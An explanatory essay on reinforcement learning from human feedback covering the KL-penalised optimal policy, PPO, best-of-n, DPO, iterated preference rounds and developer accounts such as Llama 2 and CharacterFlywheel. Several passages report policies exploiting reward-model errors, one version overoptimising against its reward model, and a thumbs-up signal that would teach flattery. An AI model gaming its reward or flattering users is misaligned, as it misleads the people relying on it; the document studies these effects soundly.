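$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

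where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the consistency of labellers.)

A few lines of algebra give the best policy, as *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) sets out. Since $R(y)=\beta\log e^{R(y)/\beta}$, both terms fit into one sum:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}.$$

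The products $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$ don't add up to 1, so we divide them by their total, $Z$:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term of $J$ is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only if $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, whose probabilities are the reference probabilities multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and rescaled to sum to 1.

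Suppose there are only three possible responses.

| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Best policy, $\beta=1$ | Best policy, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Average reward | | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.76 |
| KL from the reference (nats) | | 0 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

With $\beta=1$, the products are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Their total is 2.79, and dividing by it gives the fourth column.

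Doubling all three rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$. So if the retrained reward model spreads its scores more widely than the old one, the same $\beta$ lets the policy move further.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) points out that the best policy remains random. Its probabilities stay within a fixed factor of the reference policy's. Here the rewards span 2 units, so with $\beta=1$ no response can become more than $e^2\approx 7.4$ times as likely as under the reference policy. A response that the reference policy never produces keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

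### Getting close to it by training or by sampling

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a language model, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. One could still sample exactly from $\pi^*$ by drawing responses from the reference policy and accepting each with a probability that rises with its reward. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is wasteful. If the best response scores 1 above the average one and $\beta=0.1$, about one response in 22,000 is accepted.

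Policy-gradient training approaches the best policy in small steps. With PPO, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the system subtracts $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the score. A value network predicts the result, and training makes the response more likely if the actual result was higher than predicted. PPO also limits the size of each update.

In the three-response example, C's reward starts 1.3 above the average of 0.7, so training makes C more likely. As C becomes more likely, its penalty grows. At the best policy for $\beta=1$, the reward after the penalty is $2-\log(0.53/0.20)\approx 1.03$ for C and $0-\log(0.18/0.50)\approx 1.03$ for A. No response is then above the average after the penalty, so training has no response left to reinforce.

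PPO needs four large networks in memory: the policy, the value network, the reward model and the reference policy. It also takes extensive tuning to work at its best, according to *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). In practice, a run stops well short of the exact optimum or drifts around it, so two runs on the same reward model can produce different policies.

Best-of-$n$ sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of $n$ responses, needs no policy training, as *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes. With $n=4$, the three-response example gives A 6% of the time, B 35% and C 59%. The reward model affects these figures only through how it ranks the responses. They would stay the same if C's reward were 200 instead of 2, so a change in the reward model's scale after retraining does not affect best-of-$n$.

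The cost comes at the time of use, when every answer takes $n$ times as much computing. The KL divergence from the reference policy is also at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

a bound that *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) quotes from earlier work. For $n=16$ this is 1.8 nats, and each further nat takes nearly three times as many responses. Xiong and colleagues mention PPO training for Anthropic's Claude that moved more than 25 nats. Best-of-$n$ would need about 200 billion responses per prompt to move as far. For small movements, however, it often achieves a higher win rate than KL-penalised reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence.

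A developer can move the extra computation from use to training by fine-tuning the policy on its own best-of-$n$ responses, then repeating the process with the improved policy.

### Folding the reward model into the policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives the reward for which a given policy would be best:

$$R(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

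Every policy therefore implies a reward. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. If people preferred response $A_i$ to $B_i$, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum_i \log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(A_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A_i\mid x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(B_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B_i\mid x_i)}\right).$$

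This is the usual reward-model loss with the implied reward in place of a separate network's score. Training needs only the policy, the reference policy and a file of comparisons, and it generates no text. Refitting on a larger archive updates the reward and the policy in one step of the cycle instead of two.

Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and people prefer the first of two responses 73% of the time, which means a reward gap of 1. Compared with the reference policy, the policy must raise the odds of the first response against the second by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A change of about 5% per token is enough to produce this factor over a response of 200 tokens.

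Because the DPO loss measures change relative to the reference policy, a low loss doesn't guarantee that the policy usually writes the better response. Suppose the reference policy writes a good response 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, with a reward gap of 1 and $\beta=1$. The loss is lowest when the policy writes the good response 23% of the time. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, identify this kind of case as a failure of DPO and argue that DPO matches RLHF only if the optimal RLHF policy favours the responses people prefer. But the exact KL-penalised optimum in this example is also 23%, so a separate reward model with the same penalty would not make the good response more likely, whereas a smaller $\beta$ would.

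In each round of iterated DPO, the current policy writes new responses, a labeller compares them, and DPO trains on all the pairs collected so far. Dong and colleagues ran three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 20,000 prompts per round. They could not afford human labellers, so they used a fixed reward model trained on public preference data to score several responses to each prompt, then paired the best with the worst. On AlpacaEval 2, the supervised model had a length-adjusted win rate of 10.2%, offline DPO 22.5% and iterated DPO 31.3%. The reward model had learned from a broad mixture of datasets, so some of the gain over offline DPO may come from better labels rather than repetition.

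The reference policy can stay fixed across rounds or move to the latest policy after each round. Moving it weakens the penalty a little more each round. For example, two rounds with $\beta=1$ and the same rewards multiply each original probability by $e^{R}$ twice, which gives the last column of the table, the best policy for $\beta=0.5$. Dong and colleagues kept the supervised model as the reference policy but continued training from the last round's weights, which halved the training time without hurting performance. Wolf and colleagues instead measured the penalty from each round's new starting point, and they had to restart from the reference policy to avoid collapse.

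### Is a separate reward model worth having?

In theory, training a separate reward model should not improve on training the policy directly on the same comparisons. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods have the same solution if training is exact and the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards. New responses labelled by the reward model also add no information about people's preferences.

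Their experiments nevertheless showed a clear advantage for training on the reward model's labels. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, starting the policy and the reward model from the same checkpoint and using the same data. One version applied DPO to the original comparisons. The other sampled 25 responses per prompt from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and applied DPO with the same settings to the best and worst. On average over three seeds, GPT-4o preferred the second version's summaries. Training on the reward model's labels even improved a policy already trained with offline DPO on the same comparisons.

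Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, so the extra responses do not seem to work just by making training easier. The separate reward model predicted held-out preferences better than a DPO policy's implied reward. They suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn to judge from fewer comparisons, and the policy then only has to find responses that the reward model scores highly. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of $n$ summaries almost as well as one of the same size as the policy.

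*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also finds that separate reward models generalise better than implicit ones trained from the same language model with the same data and loss, especially when the wording of responses changes.

But the advantage depends on the labels. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on comparisons from a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and flipped some of the labels. In the iterated version, they fitted a reward model once to these comparisons and used it to label new responses in each of three rounds. The table shows the average of two win rates, one against the starting model and one against the preferred responses in the dataset.

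| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | Iterated DPO, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 41.2% | 61.8% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 44.2% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 11.3% |

With clean labels, iterated DPO beat offline DPO by nine points but took 2.67 hours instead of 0.92. With 45% of labels flipped, the reward model had learned little about quality, and three rounds of training with it left the policy far worse than offline DPO did. That much label noise is extreme, but the result shows that repeated rounds amplify whatever the reward model has learned, including its mistakes.

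Zhang and colleagues also tried an intermediate method. They fitted a separate reward model and then trained the policy on the original pairs, using the reward model's predicted probabilities alongside the recorded winners. With clean labels, the method reached 68.0% in 1.55 hours, closing half the gap without generating any new responses. It also beat both kinds of DPO at both noise levels.

Other results from 2026 favour one method or the other without an obvious pattern. In *CroCo* (2026), offline DPO raised a 9-billion-parameter model's average on Danish tasks by about 0.6 points, while DPO with fresh responses and an external reward model changed it by no more than 0.2 points. The paper attributes this to the policy exploiting the reward model's biases. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares DPO with training directly on a reward, using win rates against each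 model family's original instruction-tuned model. When training started from a supervised model, DPO did better for Qwen (82% against 74%) but much worse for Gemma (54% against 76%). When it started from the instruction-tuned models, DPO lost by more than 20 points in both families.

Differences in which network is too limited may explain the disagreement. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data, training with a separate reward model does at least as well as DPO when the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network cannot represent the best policy. When only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as training with a separate reward model. If both networks are too limited, either method can do better. They confirmed the pattern on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 with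 a simulated labeller, by freezing parts of one network or the other.

DPO's network also has a harder function to learn than a reward model, which only has to score finished responses. The probability a DPO policy gives each token has to reflect how good the likely continuations are. Shi and colleagues compare the two in a constructed two-token task where only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model's squared error can shrink as $k\log d/n$, but DPO's shrinks only as $d/n$. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, DPO needs about three times as many comparisons to reach the same error, ignoring constants.

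Before training any policy, a developer can partly check whether a separate reward model will help by measuring whether it predicts held-out human comparisons better than the policy's implied reward does. If it doesn't, there is little reason to use it. If it does, it may still not help, because the policy may exploit its errors.

### Which policies write the next responses?

Sampling both responses from the current policy lets people judge the behaviour that it is most important for the reward model to score correctly, but a well-trained policy often produces the same response twice. The two responses are identical in 67% of pairs when both come from the policy in the last column of the first table, but in only 23% when one of them comes from the reference policy. Long responses rarely match word for word, but comparing two that differ only in phrasing is almost as useless.

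Pairing the current policy with an older one makes the pairs more varied and keeps old preferences in the data. But these comparisons become too easy as the current policy improves. Once it wins 95% of them, an answer carries less than 0.3 bits of information on average.

Xiong and colleagues use two policies, and choose the second according to how much behaviour the existing comparisons cover. The main policy is always the best guess given all the data, and is judged only on its quality. The second policy is meant to make the comparisons informative, so its responses can be worse. If the existing comparisons already cover a wide range of behaviour, the second policy is the reference policy. Otherwise it is a more exploratory policy, chosen to differ from the main one in ways that the reward model is uncertain about. A limit on its KL divergence from the main policy ensures that the expected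 information justifies the departure. The theory section below discusses whether a learner needs to explore deliberately at all.

Developers have no formula for the uncertainty of a large neural network, so they use rough substitutes for the exploratory policy. They take a checkpoint from another point in the same training run, raise the sampling temperature to make responses more random, or pick the best of $n$ responses. Dong and colleagues paired the best of eight responses with the worst.

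PILAF, a more principled scheme, sometimes draws both responses from the current policy and sometimes draws one from a policy pushed further from the reference policy and the other from a policy pulled back towards it. If the current policy gives response C 80% of the time, as in the last column of the table, the policy pushed away gives it 93% of the time and the policy pulled back gives it 53% of the time. Shi and colleagues prove that with such pairs, each step of DPO points roughly in the direction that most improves the true penalised reward. The approximation is good only if the policy's implied rewards are already nearly right, and PILAF cannot make up for a policy network that is too small.

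Experiments support some mixing of the policy's responses with those of other models. *AIR* (2025) compares ways of pairing responses from an 8-billion-parameter policy and other models, with four pairs per prompt and the same spread of quality differences throughout. Pairing one policy response with each of four outside responses gave the best benchmark average, 2.6 points above pairs from the policy alone and 1.4 above pairs from other models alone. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found that letting the reward model choose both the winner and the loser from the whole pool worked better than always using the stronger outside model's response as the winner and the policy's as the loser, probably because the policy's response is sometimes better.

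### Which policy to keep

Keeping the last checkpoint takes no extra work and avoids choosing one because of a lucky score. This works well if the policy improves steadily during training, but it may not. With 45% of the labels flipped, Zhang and colleagues' third-round policy won 11% of its comparisons, while the first-round policy won 19%. Xiong and colleagues prove that at least one round produces a nearly optimal policy, but not which one, so their algorithm uses a validation set to choose among the policies from all rounds.

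The easiest way to choose a policy is to take the checkpoint with the highest average score from the reward model, but that score is biased upwards. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and each score contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten errors is 1.54 on average, so the selected checkpoint will appear better than the others by chance, and its score will overstate its quality by an average of 1.54.

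Training a policy on the same score used to select it makes the problem worse, because the reward model's errors are then no longer independent of the policy. Past the peak of the overoptimisation curve, true reward falls as the score rises, so the highest-scoring policy is among the worst.

Some of the upward bias occurs even when the score correctly measures performance on the task. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) reports 24 training runs on mathematics and programming. Picking the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark raised the average result by 1.7 to 2.0 points compared with stopping every run after the same amount of training. Some of the chosen checkpoints may really have been better, so the bias is probably smaller than that increase. The selection rule also changed which method scored higher in several comparisons where the methods differed by less than a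 point.

*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a low-compute alternative to a validation set. It scores each checkpoint by the average training reward on the recent prompts where the model is most uncertain. The checkpoints it picked were at least as good as those picked by validation. If the training rewards come from a learned reward model, however, they may be wrong on these same hard prompts.

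Fresh human comparisons avoid most of the bias because no policy has trained on them, but many are needed when checkpoints are close in quality. It takes about 400 comparisons between two checkpoints before a 55% win rate is two standard errors from a tie. Picking the checkpoint with the highest win rate also introduces selection bias. If ten checkpoints are each exactly as good as the reference policy and each plays 100 comparisons against it, the highest win rate will average about 58%, or about 52% with 1,000 comparisons each. A sensible procedure is to discard the clearly bad checkpoints using automatic scores, have people compare the rest, and measure the winner's win rate on a new batch of comparisons. The comparisons can be added to the archive afterwards, but they can't be used for validation again once a reward model has trained on them.

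Nobody seems to have measured how much human selection improves the final policy, but Dong and colleagues describe a case where the choice mattered. One of their policies reached a win rate of 44.8% on AlpacaEval 2 but had lost much of its performance on academic benchmarks. Dong and colleagues instead presented the policy that scored 31.3%, after people had judged responses to randomly chosen test prompts.

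## How do language-model developers run the loop over many rounds?

A simulated robot can learn to walk from 700 comparisons, but a chatbot needs tens of thousands or more. Developers therefore pay people to compare responses in batches over weeks or months, while the model that writes the responses changes. Developers' accounts contain fewer controlled experiments than the studies with simulated labellers, but the developers used human labels, and one also measured how the public used each new version.

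### Summaries in large batches

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early OpenAI project that collected comparisons online. Offline collection worked about as well for continuing a text in a given style, perhaps because style takes very little data to learn, but it worked less well for summarising articles. A separate problem with the summaries was that the policy mostly copied sentences from the article, and labellers liked the copies more than the researchers did.

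Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave up online collection to get better labels. They sent labellers a large batch of pairs, retrained on everything collected so far, then sent the next batch. They called this periodic collection "offline". They also trained the labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored their labels throughout. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

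The project collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The summaries came from the current policy, the initial policy, the people who had written the posts, and various baselines. A policy with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the resulting reward model, beat the post writers' own summaries 61% of the time, while a supervised model ten times as large did so 43% of the time. Part of the gain came from the trained policies writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their win rates by about five percentage points.

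Each doubling of the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 points, so going from 8,000 to 64,000 added a little over three points.

The overoptimisation curves of Gao and colleagues came from a simulated labeller, but Stiennon and colleagues had already found the same pattern with people. They trained several policies, each with a different KL penalty, against an early version of their reward model. As the policies moved further from the reference policy, people liked the summaries more at first and then less. Eventually, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences. This is a good reason not to rely on one reward model for long, but the project doesn't show how much collecting labels in repeated batches helps, because the team kept changing its procedures as labels accumulated and reported no comparison with a single large batch.

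### Fresh models every week

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic shortened the rounds to about a week. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. At each turn they saw two responses, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued from there.

One argument for short rounds is that reward models are less reliable at high scores. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first reward model and used the second to check its scores. The two agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the first gave the policy higher scores than the second did. Reward models were also less accurate on pairs in which both responses scored highly. The team's explanation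 was that the early models rarely wrote excellent responses, so people had compared few of them, and the reward model had little data for telling very good responses from ones that only looked very good.

A policy trained to score highly writes the responses that the archive of comparisons is missing. In each round, the team therefore had crowdworkers compare responses from the best policies so far, a method it called iterated online RLHF. It added these comparisons to the archive, trained new reward models on the mixture, and used those models to train new policies. Although the name includes "online", the team collected comparisons periodically, in short rounds. RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, so the team deployed several snapshots at once, from different rounds and different points in training.

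The archive of helpfulness comparisons had three parts:

- 44,000 comparisons of responses from the initial model, which the team had trained to behave as if its prompt contained examples of a good assistant.
- 52,000 comparisons of responses chosen by best-of-$n$ sampling, usually with $n=16$.
- 22,000 comparisons from about five weeks of redeploying freshly trained policies.

The final reward model, trained on all three parts, predicted 74% of held-out choices in the first part, 70% in the second and 67% in the third. People's choices become less predictable as the responses get closer in quality, so even a perfect reward model would lose accuracy. The decline therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model was worse at judging good responses.

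Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds to those trained only on the first two parts, but Bai and colleagues warn that this test was unfair. The newer policies had about 20% more data and better training settings, and their reward model could read longer conversations. The team therefore ran a controlled test of two policies with identical settings, one using the 44,000 initial comparisons and the other using about 15,000 from each of the three parts. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy that used all three parts.

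This is the best evidence from human labellers that fresher responses make better training data, but it is a single pair of runs. A third of the winning mixture came from best-of-$n$ sampling, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of weekly retraining. The pool of crowdworkers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think its quality probably improved, so any improvement in the later comparisons may be partly due to better labellers.

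### From thousands of comparisons to over a million

Meta used the same approach on a much larger scale for its Llama 2 chat models (2023). It collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last as Meta hired more labellers and they became faster. The last three batches supplied 45% of the comparisons, so even a reward model fitted to the whole archive was weighted towards recent models.

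Meta's labellers wrote a prompt, saw responses from two variants of the model, and recorded how strongly they preferred one. As the model improved, the share of pairs in the lowest category, "negligibly better" or unsure, rose sharply, while the share marked "significantly better" fell. Reward models are also least accurate on near-ties. Meta's helpfulness model predicted 81% of choices when the labeller found one response significantly better, but only 55% when the difference was negligible.

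Meta trained five successive versions of the policy. On scores from Meta's own reward models, the third version already beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety. The lead was smaller when GPT-4 was used for the comparison, although the last version still had a win rate above 60%. In a separate test with about 4,000 prompts, people preferred the 70-billion-parameter Llama model in 36% of comparisons, preferred ChatGPT in 32.5%, and rated the other 31.5% as ties. The final model was therefore about as helpful as ChatGPT, and the reward models had overstated its lead. Meta did not test how much of its progress came from collecting comparisons in rounds.

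For Llama 3 (2024), Meta ran six rounds, each with new comparisons of responses from the latest models. Labellers could now also edit the response they had chosen, which produced a three-way ranking with the edited response first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Meta's table of these comparisons gives percentages, such as 82% general English and 7% coding, but no counts.

### How quickly a reward model goes out of date

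The most detailed recent account is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from Meta. It covers 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal is to keep people engaged in conversation, and labellers compare pairs of responses by how engaging they are. Some judge the last response in a finished conversation (static annotation), while others chat with the character and judge two responses at every turn (interactive annotation).

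Between September and December 2024, the team trained four reward models, each on all the comparisons collected up to then. The table shows how often each one predicted the labellers' choices in static annotation.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
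| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model did well on the batches it had trained on but little better than chance on later ones. Accuracy was lower in interactive annotation, at 61% to 67% on training batches and 50% to 55% on later ones. The September model correctly predicted exactly half of the choices in the November batch.

Training on later batches did not reduce the reward models' accuracy on earlier ones. Accuracy on the September batch stayed about the same in static annotation and rose from 61% to 64% in interactive annotation. Nie and colleagues attribute the lack of forgetting to labelling guidelines that barely changed. They conclude that each batch contains largely distinct preferences, since training on new comparisons did little to improve accuracy on old batches.

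The size of the jump from one month to the next is somewhat suspicious, because a reward model that has learned what people find engaging should keep more of its accuracy when the conversations are a month newer. Nie and colleagues don't state whether they kept the test comparisons out of training. If they trained on those comparisons, part of the jump is memorisation. This problem doesn't affect the poor accuracy on later batches, which is strong evidence that a reward model of this kind needs frequent retraining. The table doesn't show that the old comparisons were worth keeping, because the team didn't train a reward model on the newest batch alone.

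A separate experiment shows how much noise these accuracy figures contain. Three people judged each pair, and the team tested reward models before and after training on the new labels. When the test used one randomly chosen label per pair, accuracy rose only from 59.0% to at most 60.2%. When it used only pairs on which all three people agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%. Training on single labels worked about as well as training on unanimous ones. So for subjective judgements like these, it makes sense to collect repeated labels for the test set and single labels for training.

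### Choosing a version to release

Each version started again from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The team first fine-tuned it on several kinds of data, including high-scoring responses to recent user conversations. They then used a small amount of DPO to fix urgent style and safety problems, followed by reinforcement learning against the reward model. The team chose which version to release using human comparisons with the previous version, reward-model win rates, standard benchmarks, and checks for faults such as needless refusals. A candidate also had to pass safety tests.

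Before the public launch in July 2024, people preferred each new version to the one before it only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. The reward model predicted 53.6% to 57.6%, so it overestimated every step. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the five steps from version 2 to version 7 together imply that version 7 would beat version 2 in 56% of comparisons. The separately measured win rate against GPT-4o rose from 38.5% to 46.2% over the same versions, which implies a similar figure of 58%.

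After the launch, the team tested new versions on users by giving a random 10% the new model and another 10% the current one for a week. The team measured breadth, the average share of days on which a user engaged with the characters, and depth, the total engagement of those who engaged at all. The table shows the change in each, along with the reward model's estimates of how often the new version's responses were better than the old one's, listed separately for conversations from the public and from Meta's internal testers.

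| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward-model win rate, public | Reward-model win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

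Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions improved engagement. This holds for each measure separately, but only six versions improved both, and only four improved both by a statistically significant margin.

Version 12 had the highest win rate on public conversations and was the only version to reduce depth. The team attributes this to overoptimisation, meaning that the policy had learned to exploit the reward model on the kind of conversation that dominated its training data. They then adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and they credit it with the later improvements. Their own figures don't support the rule. Version 14 broke it, with a win rate of 68.1%, and produced the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 had also been above the limit and was one of the two best versions for depth. A large gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign.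 The gap was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version, although a single failure is not enough to establish any rule.

The engagement figures also reflect changes unrelated to comparisons. Version 9 introduced image generation, which alone raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only model, as much as the version's whole gain. In version 10 the model began to send images without being asked, which the team describes as the main reason for that version's improvement. None of the tests measured whether people were better off for spending more time with the characters.

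One test did isolate the effect of fresh data. The team trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The newer prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. The test varied the prompts for reinforcement learning rather than the comparisons, but its results come from real users and agree with the finding from simulated labellers that training works best on behaviour close to the current policy's.

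### What changes while the archive grows

An archive built up over months contains comparisons from different people. Bai and colleagues found that about 20 crowdworkers had supplied roughly 80% of their early data, so a few departures could change whose preferences the reward model learned. Their researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only 63% of the time, compared with the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues reached with closer supervision. If the first group of labellers prefers the shorter of two answers 70% of the time and the group that replaces it does so 40% of the time, a reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons from each will predict 55%, which is wrong for both groups, including the one now labelling.

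Changes in the instructions have the same effect, even if the labellers stay the same. Some changes are unavoidable because new features and new faults require new questions. *CharacterFlywheel* revised its questions about individual responses throughout but kept its comparison guidelines nearly constant. For Llama 2, Meta deliberately asked for simple prompts at first and harder ones later. The average example in its archive grew from 547 tokens to 1,008. Accuracy on successive batches can therefore fall because the prompts are harder, even if the responses are no closer in quality.

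Near-ties make progress more expensive to measure. A 73% win rate stands out from a tie after about 19 comparisons, but a 55% win rate needs hundreds. Developers have also tried to get more out of the strength of each preference. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin $m$ from the score gap in the reward model's loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(A)-R(B)-m\big).$$

In the milder of two versions, the margin $m$ was 1 for a significantly better response and 0 for a negligibly better one. If the preferred response already scores 1 point higher, the slope of the loss is 0.27 without a margin and 0.5 with a margin of 1. Training therefore pushes the scores of clearly different responses further apart. Average accuracy rose only from 62.5% to 63.0%. A larger margin improved accuracy on clear differences but reduced it on near-ties. For Llama 3, Meta dropped the margin and discarded pairs with weak preferences.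 This removes many noisy labels, but also the evidence that two responses are about equally good.

A reward model can still learn from comparisons of older models' responses, but DPO trains the policy on the responses themselves. With old pairs, much of that training goes into responses the current policy would rarely write. In every round of Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model on all available comparisons but ran DPO mainly on the latest batches.

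Discarding all older responses can weaken some of a model's abilities. Meta trained the third version of Llama 2 only on high-scoring responses sampled from the second. The third version improved overall but got worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta reported that adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed this, but gave no figures.

When old conversations are used as prompts, the policy can also copy habits from them. The *CharacterFlywheel* team tried to stop its model from overusing emojis by hiding them from the reward model. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy was imitating earlier turns in the prompts. Cleaning up the comparisons would not have fixed this, so the team now edits the prompts as well.

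### Comparisons alongside AI judges and automatic checks

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends checking answers with a program, such as a test suite for code, wherever one can be written. The program costs almost nothing to run and gives the same score every time, whereas a policy can exploit the errors of a learned reward model. The guide reserves reward models trained on preferences for tasks such as open-ended helpfulness, which a program mostly can't check.

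Meta combined several kinds of judgement to select training examples for Llama 3. It kept examples that scored in the top quarter according to the reward model or received full marks from a Llama model acting as judge. The two often disagreed, and keeping examples chosen by either found more of the good ones than relying on one alone. For code, Meta also ran the programs and their tests.

In *CharacterFlywheel*, comparisons are still the main source of reward. AI judges measure faults such as preachiness and failure to follow instructions, which helps the team decide which version to release. The team also trained models to predict users' behaviour, such as whether someone would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but these signals turned out to be poor training targets. For example, people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model is thanking them or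 saying goodnight, so a policy trained on thumbs-up would learn to flatter. The team uses two of the signals to help rank candidate responses for fine-tuning and keeps all of them out of reinforcement learning.

Nie and colleagues report the losses, the accuracy of the reward models and the results of the user tests, but not how many comparisons they collected, how many people made them, or how much weight each signal carries. Their account covers one company's entertainment product. Developers of coding or research assistants may rely on comparisons much less, because programs can check more of those assistants' work.

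Recent research outside the companies' own accounts proposes closer ways of combining correctness and preference scores. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) observe in *G3PO* that developers rarely do more than add the two scores with fixed weights. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 for correctness and 0.5 for preference, while a wrong but well-written answer scores 0 and 2. With equal weights, the wrong answer wins by 2 to 1.5. *G3PO* ranks answers by correctness first and uses the preference score only to order answers that are equally correct. This consistently beat standard methods in the team's experiments. It should also suit repeated retraining, because a new reward model that spreads its scores more widely would give preference more influence in a weighted sum but wouldn't change *G3PO*'s ranking.

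Developers can also use comparisons to train a model that writes scoring criteria, rather than to score the policy directly. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a language model writes criteria for each research question. It earns a reward when its criteria give a higher score to the report that people preferred, plus smaller rewards for the criteria's format and for their quality as rated by an AI judge. The criteria are then used to score new reports while the policy trains. People's preferences therefore affect the policy only through the criteria, which a developer can read to see what the policy is being rewarded for.

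## How do dueling bandits treat the same problem?

It is hard to prove anything about a system that keeps retraining two large neural networks on answers from a changing group of labellers. Dueling bandit theory makes the problem simple enough for proofs by keeping the comparisons and the choice of pairs but dropping most of the rest. A bandit is a learner that repeatedly picks from a set of options, called arms, and learns about an arm only by picking it. In an ordinary bandit, each pick returns a number, such as a payout, while in a dueling bandit the learner picks two arms and sees only which one won.

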